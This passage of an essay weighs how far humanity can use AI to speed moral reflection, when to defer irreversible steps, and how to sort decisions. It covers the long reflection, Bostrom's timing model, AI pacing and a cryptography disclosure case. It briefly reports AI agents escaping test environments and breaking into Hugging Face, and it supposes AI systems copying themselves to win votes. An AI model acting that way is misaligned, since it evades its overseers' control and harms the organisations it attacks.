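The chess comparison fails on the point in dispute, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, and the beginner can see afterwards who won. If an AI's moral reasoning has gone wrong, a human veto may be the only thing that stops it.

Bentham's Bulldog also says that an early handover should ideally be reversible, through something like a constitutional convention. This is a sensible safeguard, but it partly conflicts with the rest of his argument. People would be most likely to take power back when the AI did something they found repugnant, and those are the decisions he most wants people not to control. Being able to reverse the handover would therefore give them back a veto, though a slower one. Without that ability, the handover would be among the most consequential irreversible steps anyone could take, and people would have to take it before the AI had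 done most of its moral thinking.

How much is at stake depends on one's values. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future in which nobody is guided by moral values would have less than a hundredth of the value of the best one. Much of the difference comes from the enormous numbers of happy digital minds that could exist in space. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now need not accept this guess. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to create it. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AI decides what to do with the rest.

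He also makes a more democratic argument. If digital minds deserve political rights and come to outnumber people, they will make most decisions by voting, and denying them the vote would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. That reply depends on whether such minds can be harmed at all, which reflection has yet to settle.

### Accepting what one doesn't understand

Even if an AI's moral advice were reliable, many philosophers think there is something wrong with simply taking it. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but realizes it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend and believes the friend's answer that eating meat is wrong. Eleanor may now have a true belief, but she couldn't explain why eating meat is wrong or work out whether wearing leather is wrong too.

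People rely on doctors and engineers in the same way, and few object. When thousands of lives depend on a decision, getting it right matters more than whether the official understands why. The better reason to want understanding is the practical one that someone who doesn't know the reasons for a conclusion can't tell when changed circumstances undermine it, and won't notice if the adviser starts giving bad advice. An official could reasonably defer to AI on choices that are easy to undo, but insist on taking the time to understand those that aren't.

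### Learning and becoming

In 2018, MacAskill suggested that humanity might want to spend 10,000 years reflecting on its values before settling the long-term future. Some people in the field now think that with AI it might take months or even weeks. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges (2026), a researcher at Forethought, thinks this view confuses two things.

*Learning* means coming to more accurate beliefs, and AI can speed it up enormously. People will probably defer to AI on factual questions, as they already do to experts, but understanding the answers for themselves will still take time. *Becoming* means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges thinks this happens only through experience and practice, on the timescale of a human life.

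Suppose an AI simulated a thousand years of your reflection and told you that a wiser version of you would give up your desire for revenge. You would still want revenge, because you would have learned about a possible future self without becoming that person. It also isn't obvious that you should defer to that self, since a different way of reflecting might have produced another one, and the AI can't tell you which has authority over you. You would have to choose between them, which is part of the reflection you were trying to skip. Torges thinks AI can help you become a wiser person only in the way a mentor, coach or friend does.

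Bentham's Bulldog had already replied to this sort of view. If you are about to drink something poisoned and would refuse it if you knew, you have a reason to refuse it now. In the same way, he thinks, you have a reason to pursue now whatever you would value after more reflection. But the drinker already wants to stay alive and lacks only a fact, whereas someone who is told to give up revenge lacks the desire to do so. The reply works best if there are moral facts that any clear-thinking person would care about. Torges accepts that AI could speed up the discovery of such facts, but adds that people might find them alien or abhorrent and have no desire to follow them.

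Torges offers no measurements, and some people change their minds in less than a lifetime. Voters at the deliberative poll near Dallas changed their views on immigration in a long weekend, but these were views on policy, and revising them may have required little more than learning about the issue. Many Americans took years to support same-sex marriage, often doing so after someone they loved came out.

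### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Torges's distinction matters because, by Amdahl's law, the slow part of reflection limits the whole. Let *h* be the share of reflection that needs human time, and let AI do the rest *s* times faster. Reflection as a whole then speeds up by

r = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If 80% of reflection can run 100 times faster and 20% can't speed up at all,

r = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 1 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8.

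If a society would need ten years to think something through, and AI helps it do eight years of that work in about a month, the rest still takes two years. That is too slow if events have sped up tenfold, because the society then has only one year to finish.

Better AI hardly helps. If the machine's share took no time at all, the speed-up would rise only from 4.8 to 5. To match a tenfold speed-up of events with AI that works 100 times faster, the human share has to satisfy

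h + (1 − h)/100 ≤ 1/10,

which means that *h* can be at most about 9%.

| Share that needs human time | Speed-up if AI does the rest 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI does the rest instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 9.1% | 10 | 11 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |

Nobody knows what the share is, and it surely differs from one question to another. Deciding how to compensate people for a new kind of accident may be nearly all learning, while deciding what people owe to a new kind of mind may be largely becoming. People can also do some of the slow work in parallel. Ten cities could try ten different rules for AI companions at once, which would teach people more in a given year but wouldn't make each trial any faster. AI could also add to the human share by producing more arguments than anyone has time to read.

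An AI mediator leaves people to form opinions and listen to each other, so *h* stays fairly high. An AI philosopher lowers it, but somebody still has to assess the results. Only a handover brings it close to zero. On Torges's view, a handover leaves out the human part of reflection rather than speeding it up. A few months later, the people who ordered it would find themselves in a world designed for the values they might have had after thousands of years, while still holding the values they started with. Torges doubts that this would obviously be the right choice. In *AI-era philosophy must rediscover the lost art of taking our time*, the philosopher Oderberg (2026) makes the related complaint that in academic life the product has come to count for more than the process.

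### Whether time is the main problem

These proposals assume that people mostly need to do more reflection. *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) argues that the deeper problem is that people are bad at it, and that the phrase "long reflection" wrongly suggests they mainly lack time to think. According to Dai, people have no moral theory free of serious problems, and they are poor at philosophy and long-range strategy without realizing how poor. Dai also thinks that much of their morality is a competition for status, and that flattery or a plausible-sounding argument can easily mislead them.

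If Dai is right, a higher value of *r* could mean making the same mistakes sooner. Someone who mainly wants to impress their political allies could use AI to get through five times as many arguments for what the allies already believe. Humans have nevertheless made moral progress over a very long period, for reasons nobody fully understands. Dai takes some hope from this and wants to preserve the conditions in which it can continue. This is a reason to be careful about shortcuts, because if people don't know why the process works, they can't be sure which parts of it AI can safely leave out.

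Toby Ord, the philosopher who helped develop the idea of a long reflection, replied that he saw the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He had always imagined a messy process involving politics, religion and civil society as well as philosophy, and thought that correcting such flaws would be part of it. He wasn't fully convinced by Dai's list, and said he wasn't sure how to make sense of the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. Another reader objected that some of the flaws may be useful, because a society that gave its highest status to people who theorize might not get much done.

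In the same discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a commenter suggested that moral progress may happen because ideas improve as they pass through a large network of people with different blind spots, who point out one another's errors. If people leave much of their thinking to AI, a few models that produce huge amounts of similar text could dominate that network. If a million citizens asked the same model whether deleting an AI is wrong, their views might look like a million independent opinions but be closer to a single opinion.

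Some of the proposals include a partial remedy. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading companies' AIs to agree on a plan before handing power to them, and Shulman's AIs would differ in how they reason. A model could also introduce people to moral traditions they would never meet among their neighbours. But AIs from different companies learn from much the same text, so they may agree for the wrong reasons. The Habermas Machine's simple safeguard was to have everyone write down their own opinion before the AI wrote anything. On harder questions, people would need time to form their own view first, so they would do more of the reflection themselves and AI would save less time.

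## Proposals to defer irreversible steps

If people have to do much of their moral reflection themselves, they could put off whatever they can't undo until they have done more of it, and let everything else go ahead. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry working separately, showed when such a delay is worthwhile. Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wild land. An owner who leaves it wild this year can still build on it next year, but nobody can turn a housing estate back into wilderness. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. This is *option value*, the extra worth of keeping a choice open when one may learn more before making it. (Economists often call Arrow and Fisher's version quasi-option value.)

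### When waiting pays

Suppose a country is considering whether to give AI systems the vote. It could hardly take the vote back, because the new voters would soon outnumber everyone else. If the systems are beings that can be wronged, the step is worth +100, and if they aren't, it is worth −120. The government thinks there is a 60% chance that they are. Acting now is worth

(0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) = 60 − 48 = 12,

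so it looks like a good idea. Now suppose that waiting costs 20, partly because the systems may suffer an injustice in the meantime. If reflection settles the question, the government will take the step only if it is right, and waiting is worth

(0.6 × 100) − 20 = 40.

But reflection might settle nothing. Let *q* be the probability that it succeeds. If it fails, the government goes ahead anyway, because the step still looks worth 12. Waiting is then worth

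60q + 12(1 − q) − 20 = 12 + 48q − 20,

which is more than 12 only if 48q is more than 20, or *q* is above about 0.42. The 48 is the expected loss that a clear answer would prevent.

A wait in which nobody learns anything therefore loses 20 and gains nothing, however alarming the step may be. The case for waiting also depends on the step being irreversible. If the government could withdraw the vote at a total loss of 10 instead of 120, acting now would be worth 60 − 4 = 56, which is more than even a wait certain to produce the answer would be worth. In practice, nobody can put reliable numbers on such a decision, and people who disagree about the moral question will also disagree about how bad each mistake would be.

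Someone also has to act on the conclusions of moral reflection. Lukas Gloor, in an article excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), criticizes the idea that humanity should concentrate on surviving and leave moral philosophy to its descendants. Gloor argues that if wise and careful people end up in charge, they will already have avoided most of the worst futures. He expects most suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before such people gain control. In the example, *q* should therefore be the probability that reflection succeeds and that those in power act on its conclusions. If these probabilities are 80% and 50%, *q* is 0.4, which is just too low.

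### The long reflection

William MacAskill and Toby Ord apply this reasoning to humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future, then spend a long time working out what is of value, and only then set about achieving it. The middle stage is the *long reflection*. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)" for it, according to the article *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years. MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in 2018 but also spoke that year of "a million years or something", so these figures are not estimates.

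MacAskill thinks even periods this long are short compared with the billions of years that humanity or its successors might last. He compares them to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same share as seven hours out of an 80-year life.

MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people debating what matters, with far more knowledge and intelligence than people have now. They would not yet settle other star systems or commit civilization to one plan, but they could make changes that seem good on almost any moral view, such as becoming better at empathy. AI could supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but people would make the judgments, at least at first. MacAskill said that telling obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do". If people still disagreed after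 this debate, they might compromise by devoting different parts of the universe to different values.

More recently MacAskill has written about *viatopia*, a state of society from which humanity could reach a very good future. Viatopia need not include a long wait, since AI might do much of the thinking quickly. Torges doubts that values can change that fast. A passage quoted in *peterbarnett's shortform*, a series of forum posts, compares viatopia to the education of a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but can still keep options open.

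### Objections to a long wait

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that humanity could avoid irreversible change for so long. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that many small choices tend to push in the same direction and, within a few decades, add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost. For example, cities came to depend on cars without anyone deciding that they should. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. People might also come to see a static world as ideal. If ending the arrangement required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

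The best reply to Hanson's objection is to forbid only a few steps that nobody could undo and let ordinary life change. Hanson answers that almost anything short of extinction can be reversed if people spend enough, so someone would still have to decide how expensive a reversal must be before a step counts as irreversible. He is right, but a ban on launching spacecraft to other stars would require inspecting launch sites, not people's homes. His objection is strong against freezing society but much weaker against postponing a few large projects. Society would still change during this narrower delay, however, and its values might drift too.

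In a 2020 blog post, Felix Stocker objected to the order of the stages, arguing that humanity can't become safe before making any irreversible choices, because becoming safe requires some of them. People may have to decide how to govern the world, whether to enhance their minds and whether to settle other planets as insurance. Defenders can reply with another of MacAskill's comparisons, that lost travellers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where they are going. But a government strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might also be strong enough to prevent anyone from replacing it. It seems better to concede that the stages overlap, and to make each step towards safety as easy to undo as possible. Many decisions about advanced AI will also come before humanity is safe, so reflection that starts afterwards would be too late to inform them.

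People might also think less well in a world where little depended on their thinking. Some false beliefs lead to losses in war and trade. Without such pressures, the ideas that spread might be the most flattering ones or those best at silencing critics. If the economy stopped growing, people could gain mostly at one another's expense, and moral arguments would help them do it. Japan closed itself to most foreigners for more than 200 years with no obvious leap in moral understanding.

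Postponing the settlement of distant stars would not require the economy to stop, and the solar system has plenty of room for growth. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wants many different societies, with fairly free migration between them so that people can show which they prefer. This would continue the experiments in living that Elizabeth Anderson considers essential to moral progress. But MacAskill also suggests rules to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest, and these might force the most attractive country to close its borders.

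### Lives lost while waiting

Delay can also kill people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. In his example, people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. Building it at once would raise their life expectancy even if the chance that it killed everyone were nearly 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years.

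The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *k* the rate at which research reduces it. People die at a rate *m* of 1 in 40 a year now and would die at a rate *n* of 1 in 1,400 afterwards. In his simplest model of timing, the wait that gives living people the most expected years is

t = (1/k) × ln[p(m + k) / (m − n)],

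or no wait at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table shows what the formula gives for three levels of initial risk.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

If a year's wait cuts a 20% risk by a tenth of its current level, the risk falls to 18%, a gain of about two percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and superintelligence would have saved four-fifths of them, or 2% of the population. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is short.

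When Bostrom adds complications to the model, caring less about distant years usually lengthens the wait, and expecting a much better life afterwards shortens it. Old, ill or poor people have more reason to hurry than young, comfortable people. He expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so in many versions of the model it is best to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before wide use. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

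The calculation leaves out future generations. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom apparently replied that he wouldn't endorse this perspective all things considered. He showed in 2003 that a very long delay that makes extinction less likely can be the best choice for someone who counts future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people would refuse a large risk of everyone dying in exchange for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

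The strongest objection to delaying for moral reflection comes from the table's first column. If reflection reduces the chance of a terrible mistake by only 1% a year, people alive today gain nothing by waiting unless the risk is very high. But this applies only to delays that hold back something people need to survive, and waiting another century to claim a distant galaxy would not do that. MacAskill also suggests that humanity might solve poverty and other urgent problems before the long reflection begins, in which case most of the daily deaths Bostrom cites wouldn't count against it.

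A delay can also entrench people's values. Schools and laws would pass on whatever views prevailed when the delay began, and a view could win because its supporters were patient or had more children. Bostrom describes another way a delay might never end. Leaders could keep postponing a risky launch, just as a swimmer who dreads cold water may keep deciding to go in a minute later. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

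### Rivals who do not wait

A delay gains little if someone else takes the step anyway. In the voting example, suppose another country might take the same step during the wait, with the same consequences for everyone. If the chance of that were above about 58%, waiting would not be worthwhile, even if reflection were certain to settle the question.

This objection dominated arguments in 2026 about *pacing*, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as controlling when developers reach a given level of AI capability. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible. In September, after AI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also called for pacing. The Atlantic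 Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) then presented experts' assessments of the companies' new commitments. An Associated Press-NORC poll, quoted in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Critics replied that a slowdown would help China, a view expressed in the headline of Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

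Forethought examined the objection in October. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could slow down without falling behind China because its main advantage is computing power. It has about nine times as much as China, while its lead in research is only a few months. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead and still match China's pace later with a fraction of its own computers.

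The same advantage would let the United States run more AI workers. If China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research, it has half a unit left for running AI. If the United States, with nine units, spent the same half unit on research, it would have 8.5 left, or 17 times as much. Parrack adds that haste can itself cause delays, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A lead is also worth little if spies can steal it, and a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. Lifland and colleagues argue that American restraint would slow China too, by leaving its companies less to copy.

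Parrack calls the analysis preliminary and assumes that pacing is good for safety. Pacing would help moral reflection only in a limited way. Companies would develop new models more slowly but keep using the ones they had, so obedient AI would still carry out orders as fast as before. The United States might even have more AI agents at work, because it could run them on computers no longer needed for research. The public would have more time to think before the next unfamiliar kind of AI arrived, but the plan would not delay misuse of the current kind.

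A lead that gives a country room to slow down may also make an agreement harder. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) requires restraint from China in return. But Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions. An argument published by Lawfare suggests that agreement is easier when the two sides are close. If winning is worth +100 and losing −100, a country with an 80% chance of winning expects to gain 60 from the race, while a country with a 50% chance expects to gain nothing. But each side would need to believe the race was close, and governments often overestimate their chances.

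### Shorter and narrower delays

Bostrom describes three ways to pause AI development. The leading company could use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up, but current leads last only months. A government could impose a pause, which might last longer but could push the work abroad or into military projects. Or several governments could ban the work together, which would need strict enforcement and could become permanent. He suggests a milder version of this joint ban, in which the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

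A pause could backfire if chips and algorithms kept improving during it, because AI might leap ahead once the pause ended. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to accept another. Governments can prepare before choosing a date. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue on AI to work out joint guidelines and ways to verify compliance, which it says would create option value for cooperation. If inspectors and equipment were ready, leaders could agree on a pause in days instead of spending months arguing about how to verify it.

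A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Adding one to a pause would address Hanson's fear that a few people could keep the arrangement going forever, because supporters of the pause would have to win a vote each time. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended this way in 2004, after ten years, when Congress didn't renew it. But renewal can also become routine. Congress gave 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date and in 2006 made 14 of them permanent. Governments could also attach a sunset clause to a permission, such as a licence to let AI run a public service, but that only helps if human staff can take over again when the licence runs out.

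Under a plan like the "intelligence explosion convention" that Forethought has written about, governments would agree in advance to meet when AI progress accelerated sharply. They might find it easier to agree on fair rules before they knew who would be ahead. A fixed date may be a poor choice because nobody knows when AI will raise the hardest questions. But it would be hard to choose a trigger that everyone can check. If the trigger were a doubling of one company's pace of improvement, Anthropic might already have met it by METR's estimate, though outsiders can't fully check that estimate.

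A convention would also take time. The one that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 took almost four months. If events sped up tenfold, more than three years' worth of change would happen while the delegates met. They would have to prepare drafts beforehand, or get companies to pause until they had finished.

Claims in space, at least those on other star systems, are easier to postpone. Forethought (2026) examined whether a first mover could lock everyone else out of space. The Outer Space Treaty's ban on national claims might not prevent this, because a member can leave with a year's notice, and a 2015 US law lets companies own what they mine. MacAskill has considered dividing the universe equally among everyone alive and letting them trade. He thought the result might be fairly good, but if there is a correct moral view, many owners might not find it. A division would also be hard to undo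 once people had built on their shares.

Antarctica is a precedent for leaving such questions open. Seven countries had claimed parts of it, and some of the claims overlapped. The 1959 treaty neither accepted nor rejected them but barred new claims while it remains in force, and governments have kept to it for more than 60 years. It helped that few people expected to make money there soon. The nearer parts of space may be more tempting, but there is little reason to hurry to distant galaxies. The expansion of the universe carries them out of reach so slowly that waiting 10,000 years would lose only a few in every million.

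## Criteria for choosing which decisions need slow deliberation

People can't postpone every decision they make with AI, though some can wait, such as a country's decision on whether to give AI systems the vote. Suppose a hospital's ethics committee has 200 hours a year to review 1,000 proposed uses of AI. If it divides the time equally, it spends 12 minutes on each, whether the AI would schedule cleaners or decide who receives a kidney. If a simple rule approves 950 of them without review, the committee can spend four hours on each of the other 50. Making every decision wait also tempts people to avoid review, as users of AI agents did when they switched off approval requests. Somebody therefore has to sort the decisions, and the sorting has to be much quicker than the deliberation.

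### Six criteria

*Irreversibility* is how much money, time or loss of life it would take to undo a step. *Scale* is how many people or other beings a decision affects, how seriously and for how long. A moral question is *contested* if informed people who agree on the facts still disagree about it. These are all reasons to take a decision seriously, but they don't show that waiting would improve it. Whether to wait also depends on whether *more thought is likely to help*, because someone could find new evidence or hear from new people, and on the *harm from delay*, meaning what people lose in the meantime. As the option value calculation showed, a wait in which nobody learns anything brings losses and no benefit. It also matters whether *those affected have a say*. If they don't, decision-makers should use the delay to give them one, since people who reason alone tend to reach conclusions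 that suit themselves.

Combining the six criteria into one score would hide the difference between decisions that are only hard to undo and those that are also morally contested. Deleting the wrong file may be irreversible, but nobody needs to deliberate about whether doing so by accident is bad. The owner needs a backup and someone to check the file's name. Slow moral deliberation is for decisions that are both hard to undo and contested, and only when it has some chance of helping before the delay does too much harm.

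### Sorting schemes already in use

American universities sort research on people into three tiers. Studies in listed low-risk categories, such as anonymous surveys, are *exempt* from further ethics review. Other studies that pose no more risk than daily life can get an *expedited* review, usually by one member of the ethics board, who can approve a study but can't reject it. Riskier studies go to the full board. *A Framework for Navigating Institutional Review Board (IRB) Oversight* gives trials of unapproved drugs and research involving general anaesthesia as examples.

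Few studies go to full board review. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, 67% were exempt, 23% had an expedited review and 3% went to the full board, according to UCCS's *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* lists an accrediting body's median times as about 10 days for exempt studies, 18 for expedited ones and 42 for full review. Full review isn't always slower, though. In one quarter, Indiana's own median was 14 days for full review and 21 for expedited. These turnaround times measure only speed, and it is much harder to find out how many people the reviews protect.

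US environmental law reserves slow review for an even smaller share of decisions. Since 1970 federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. They keep lists of *categorical exclusions*, kinds of action that normally do little harm, and skip the detailed study for these unless a case is unusual. By one White House estimate, about 95% of reviews end this way, and fewer than 1% lead to a full environmental impact statement, which often takes years. In 2009 the agency that oversaw offshore drilling used an exclusion for BP's plan to drill the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Such wells were a poor category to exclude because, although most had done little harm, a rare failure could be catastrophic.

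Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, used a simpler test based mainly on whether a decision can be reversed. In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), he called consequential decisions that are nearly or completely irreversible "one-way doors" and said companies should make them slowly. He considered most decisions two-way doors, which small groups can make quickly because they can reverse a wrong choice. In a later letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he suggested making most decisions with about 70% of the information one would like to have.

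Bezos thought that large companies tend to use their slowest process for nearly everything and invent less as a result. The opposite mistake attracts less notice, he wrote in a passage quoted in Old School Value's *Jeff Bezos Letter Better than Warren Buffett’s?*, because companies that rush irreversible decisions fail before they get large. His own evidence may be skewed in the same way, since Amazon is one of the survivors. The reversibility test also doesn't specify for whom a decision must be reversible. A company that closes a warehouse and reopens it a year later may be roughly where it started, but workers who sold their homes and moved away are not.

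### What can wait for better advice

None of these schemes allows for the possibility that much better advice will soon be available. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave until very capable AI can help. They wouldn't leave a problem that arises before such AI exists, one that people can solve only for a limited time, or one whose solution takes years of preparation that AI can't shorten. By their criteria, searching for new drugs by hand can wait, because a later AI could soon overtake the work. They think nanotechnology can mostly wait too, though a few people should start learning about it. Rules for autonomous weapons can't wait, because governments are setting precedents now.

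Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has a reason to share. The harm from delay can therefore stay low for years and then rise sharply, and anyone who sorts decisions only by the harm from waiting another month will miss this. The tests also depend on people being able to tell when an AI's advice is good, which is least certain for contested moral questions.

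### Decisions that change the people who make them

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit thought that the usual theory of rational choice, which weighs costs and benefits, works only for medium-sized decisions. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compared it to Newton's physics, which fails for the very small and the very large. *Transformative Choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021) gives planning the week's groceries as an example of a medium decision. Picking one of several identical boxes of corn flakes is a small decision, and deliberating over it would be silly. A big decision changes the values and beliefs that a person uses to decide.

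Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He had a child, became boring and was happy. It isn't clear whether the decision should be judged by what he wanted before or after he became a parent, and more thought beforehand wouldn't have settled it. She pointed out that although marriage is rare in one person's life, it is common in a population, so people can learn something from how it goes for others. The first country to give AI systems political rights would have no earlier cases to learn from.

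In Ji's account, a person who knowingly faces a big decision is *opting*, while someone who reaches one by small steps without noticing is *drifting*. She argues that an AI adviser can turn opting into drifting by presenting a ranked list or a probability of success, which makes a decision about what kind of life to lead look like a medium-sized one. She describes a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, then finds that AI has changed the junior jobs the degree was supposed to lead to. Ji doesn't measure how often this happens, and students misjudged the job market long before AI. But if Ji is right, a scheme that relies on people to notice their big decisions will miss many of them.

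When people can learn the value of a decision only by living with it, taking small steps is an obvious approach, but it is also how people drift into outcomes they never chose. Before they start, they need to set a point at which someone will ask whether to go on.

### Five cases

The table applies the six criteria to five decisions. The entries are rough judgments. Someone who is sure that AI systems can't be harmed, for instance, would fill in the third case differently.

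| | An agent's large purchase | Deleting a company database | Legal status for AI systems | Claims to resources in space | Publishing weaknesses in encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Low if the seller accepts returns | Total without a backup | High for votes, lower for basic protections | High for distant star systems | Total |
| Scale | One buyer | A company and its customers | Everyone, perhaps including the AI systems | Potentially vast | Most people who use the internet |
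| Contested? | Rarely | No | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Would more thought help? | A little | A quick check would | Yes, but it may settle nothing | Probably | Yes, mainly on practical matters |
| Cost of delay | Usually small | Usually small | Possible injustice to AI systems | Small for distant stars | Grows if others find the weaknesses |
| Do those affected have a say? | The buyer does | Customers rarely do | AI systems don't | Most people don't | Very few do |
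| Treatment | Confirm above a set price | Keep a copy and have a second person check | Try limited protections and postpone votes | Agree soon to wait | Warn people, withhold the methods and set a review date |

The purchase and the deletion don't ordinarily need moral reflection. A company can make most deletions reversible by keeping a copy for a week or two. It can't keep copies forever, partly because people may have a right to have their data erased. European law generally gives companies a month to act on an erasure request.

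The legal status of AI systems involves several decisions, some of which can be made sooner than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists protection from torture, the option to be switched off, the right to earn wages and own property, and political representation. A government could ban cruel treatment of AI systems for five years and see what drawbacks the ban has. It should be much slower to grant votes, because under "one AI instance, one vote" most power would go to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

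The question of who should own what in space can wait, but governments may have to agree quickly to delay it so that people have time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could agree not to send settlers or machines to other stars for now, or not to do so without wide approval. They expect major new agreements on space by about 2027, and note that the last important one has stood for nearly 60 years.

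### The encryption case

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there, but publishing the methods would let many more people exploit them. The companies withheld the methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had already told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

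Anthropic had treated a similar discovery differently a little over four months earlier. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Publication was as irreversible in July as in December, but the possible harm was far smaller.

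Withholding the methods mainly gives organizations time to make repairs. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, newer "post-quantum" standards don't share the weaknesses, and both companies moved up their own switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. But the delay also slows legitimate research, and the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that this won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Announcing that the weaknesses exist may encourage adversaries to look for them, but saying nothing would have given most organizations no reason to switch quickly.

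The main flaw in the process was that very few people had a say. People all over the world rely on this cryptography, and the government the companies consulted has networks to protect but also spies who might want to use the weaknesses. Outsiders can't judge whether secrecy was justified, because the companies are keeping the evidence secret. There is a partial solution for ordinary software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for them, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Replacing cryptography takes much longer, but the companies could still set a date for an independent group to review whether the methods need to stay secret.

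### Small decisions that add up

The economist Alfred Kahn described the *tyranny of small decisions* in 1966. His example was the passenger railway in Ithaca, New York, the only reliable way in and out of town in bad weather. In fine weather, people drove, flew or took the bus, and the railway lost so much money that it stopped carrying passengers. Each traveller made a sensible choice and could choose differently next time, but nobody asked the residents whether to keep the railway. If 20,000 residents would each have paid $10 a year to keep it as a standby, ticket sales left out $200,000 a year of its value to them.

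A city council could lose its ability to run a benefits office in the same way. It lets AI answer letters, then draft decisions, then make the easy ones. It could reverse any of these steps within a week, so it treats each one as a two-way door. Five years later, the staff who knew how to do the work have left. This is a small example of Hanson's point about accumulated change.

One remedy is to keep a running total of the decisions AI makes and review it at a level fixed in advance, such as a quarter of all decisions. American environmental rules issued in 1978 required agencies to consider the combined effect of actions that are minor individually. On a much larger scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing that an "intelligence explosion" has begun once AI does, for example, half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without such a trigger, each advance may look too modest to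 justify an alarm.

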